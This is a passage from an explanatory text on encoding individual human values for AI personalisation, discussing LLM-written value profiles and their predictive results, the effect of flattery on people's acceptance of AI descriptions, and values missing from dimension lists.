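Another approach describes a person in free text instead of with weights on a fixed list. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and list the values that might explain them. A second model then used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the rest.

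They measured how much each kind of information about a person improved the predictions:

usable information = average loss without the information − average loss with it

This is the same kind of loss used for a reward model. For example, if a profile raises the probability of the person's actual rating from 50% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the profile provides 0.18 units of usable information. Dividing this by the usable information in the person's raw ratings gives the share that the profile keeps.

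The table compares three kinds of information across the four largest collections of ratings. The examples are up to 32 of the person's own ratings (16 for toxicity), and the profiles come from the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| What the ratings were about | Demographics | Value profile | Examples | Share kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public opinion | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
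| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxicity in conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Moral judgements | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Facts such as age, sex and education added almost nothing, except on public opinion, where political party and ideology were highly predictive. The profiles did far better on hate speech and toxicity, which suggests they captured something about individuals that their social groups didn't explain.

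The wording of the profiles also affected the predictions in sensible ways. Sorensen and colleagues gave another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. In one example, the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, and one profile put individual liberty first while the other put the collective good first. The model matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection.

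### What the lost information could be

The profiles lost 24% to 29% of the usable information on public opinion, hate speech and toxicity. A developer could treat this loss as a first estimate of the share of people's standards that words do not capture. The result for moral judgements seems to support that reading. The "raters" in that collection were written values, rights and duties instead of people, and each had its own set of judgements. Their standards were already in words, and the profiles lost only 6%.

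But how much information was lost depended heavily on which language model wrote the profile. Profiles from the smaller Gemma 2 9B kept only 43% of the information on public opinion and 18% on hate speech, and made predictions about toxicity slightly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind current models, so part of its loss probably came from poor writing rather than from a limit on what language can express.

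The instructions also asked the model for general beliefs and told it to avoid details specific to one question, so they would exclude a person's strong reaction to one particular insult. Raw ratings also contain information that has little to do with values, such as a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which a list of values would probably leave out.

One result on toxicity suggests that text can keep more information than the individual profiles did. When the researchers assigned each person one of eight existing profiles instead of writing a new one, the text kept 93% of the information, compared with 71% for individual profiles. However, they had trained the predicting model on those eight texts, so it could have learned how each group rated and used the text mainly as a label for the group.

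The true loss could also be larger than these figures, because the profile is compared with a few dozen ratings, not the person's whole standard. If our reader objects strongly to jokes in condolence messages but no example contains one, both the examples and the profile will miss that objection, so it won't count as lost. For moral judgements, the original written value provided 0.358 units of information, more than the 0.305 from 32 examples, so the examples had missed something.

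Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and that the language model may then choose one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles, but they didn't ask any of the raters whether the profiles were right. Their results are therefore evidence that bears on how well the profiles predict ratings, but not on whether the raters would endorse them.

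### Flattering descriptions

People who check a profile may accept it because it is flattering or would fit almost anyone. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave people general personality statements that he said were specific to them, and they rated the statements as highly accurate.

In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) tested how much flattery affects people's ratings of predictions about themselves. After an investment game, 238 people read predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly made by AI and by other methods. The predictions were actually written in advance and assigned at random. Half the people read that they were rational investors who would do well, and half that they were impulsive and would do worse. On average, people rated the flattering predictions 4.9 out of 7 for validity and the unflattering ones 3.7. They rated how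 personal the predictions seemed at 5.2 and 3.7, respectively. After adjusting for other factors, Lee put these differences at 36% and 42%.

If most people really do invest sensibly, the flattering predictions may have been true more often. But the predictions only seemed personal, since none of them depended on how the person had played. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), which reports on the same 238 people, found that those who believed the AI predictions more also tended to believe astrological predictions more. Whether someone accepts a description may therefore depend partly on how readily they believe such claims in general.

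Flattery can distort corrections. Our reader might keep a flattering statement that predicts nothing and remove an accurate but unflattering one, such as "You mark down slightly foreign phrasing". A developer who wants to follow the values people endorse should respect that removal, but record it as a rejected habit rather than as evidence that the habit doesn't exist.

Researchers can include false descriptions to test how much a person's acceptance means. Sguerra and colleagues mixed five descriptions of other people's taste with each listener's own. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted with an AI companion for a month before judging its account of their values. In one stage, also described in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), they rated four AI imitations of themselves without knowing how each worked. One used their chats, one used their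 answers to a values survey, one had their values reversed, and one was random. If someone accepts the reversed version almost as readily as the others, their approval is weak evidence that an imitation is accurate.

The false descriptions need to be as well written and as flattering as the real ones. People in that study judged the imitations by their style, justifications and how strongly they expressed a value, as well as by the values themselves. A reader might therefore reject a correct account of their values because it sounded too forceful. The AI's account also changed how people saw their own values, so someone who accepts a description may be adopting it rather than recognising it.

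The screen can also encourage agreement. In the film experiment, people who could change levels saw one already selected, so agreeing took the least effort. A developer could test for this, much as Wu did with swapped responses, by occasionally preselecting a level that contradicts the reader's choices and counting how often the reader corrects it.

### Values missing from the list

People can correct only the statements they see. The ten dimensions for moral dilemmas were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure. None of them was kindness, fairness or avoiding harm. Someone who always picked the action that hurt the fewest people might see "You value social harmony" and accept it as close enough.

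Wojtowicz and colleagues also made a list of 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, though they didn't test it with people. It includes conciseness, emotional resonance and formality, but not accuracy, even though truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey. Accuracy may be missing because the language model's instructions were to avoid general judgements of quality. The 15 dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation among the responses, compared with about 15% for ten dimensions on dilemmas or films. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, but a low figure means a greater chance that the list is missing something people value.

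The way the researchers shortened the list can also exclude values. For the two experiments, they kept the ten dimensions on which the options varied most. A quality that rarely varies, such as getting the dead person's name right, would probably be left out, even though our reader would reject a message that got the name wrong.

Restraint isn't on the list for chatbot responses either. After choosing B over A, our reader might see "You value conciseness" and accept it. The system would then have the reader's approval for the wrong value.

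The developer can use the reader's choices to find dimensions missing from the list. The system could find pairs of messages that score the same on every named dimension and show each pair to the reader several times on different days. If the reader keeps picking the same message from a pair, something missing from the list probably explains the preference. The developer could then ask what the preferred messages have in common, or have a language model suggest new dimensions, and keep any dimensions that predict the reader's choices on new pairs.
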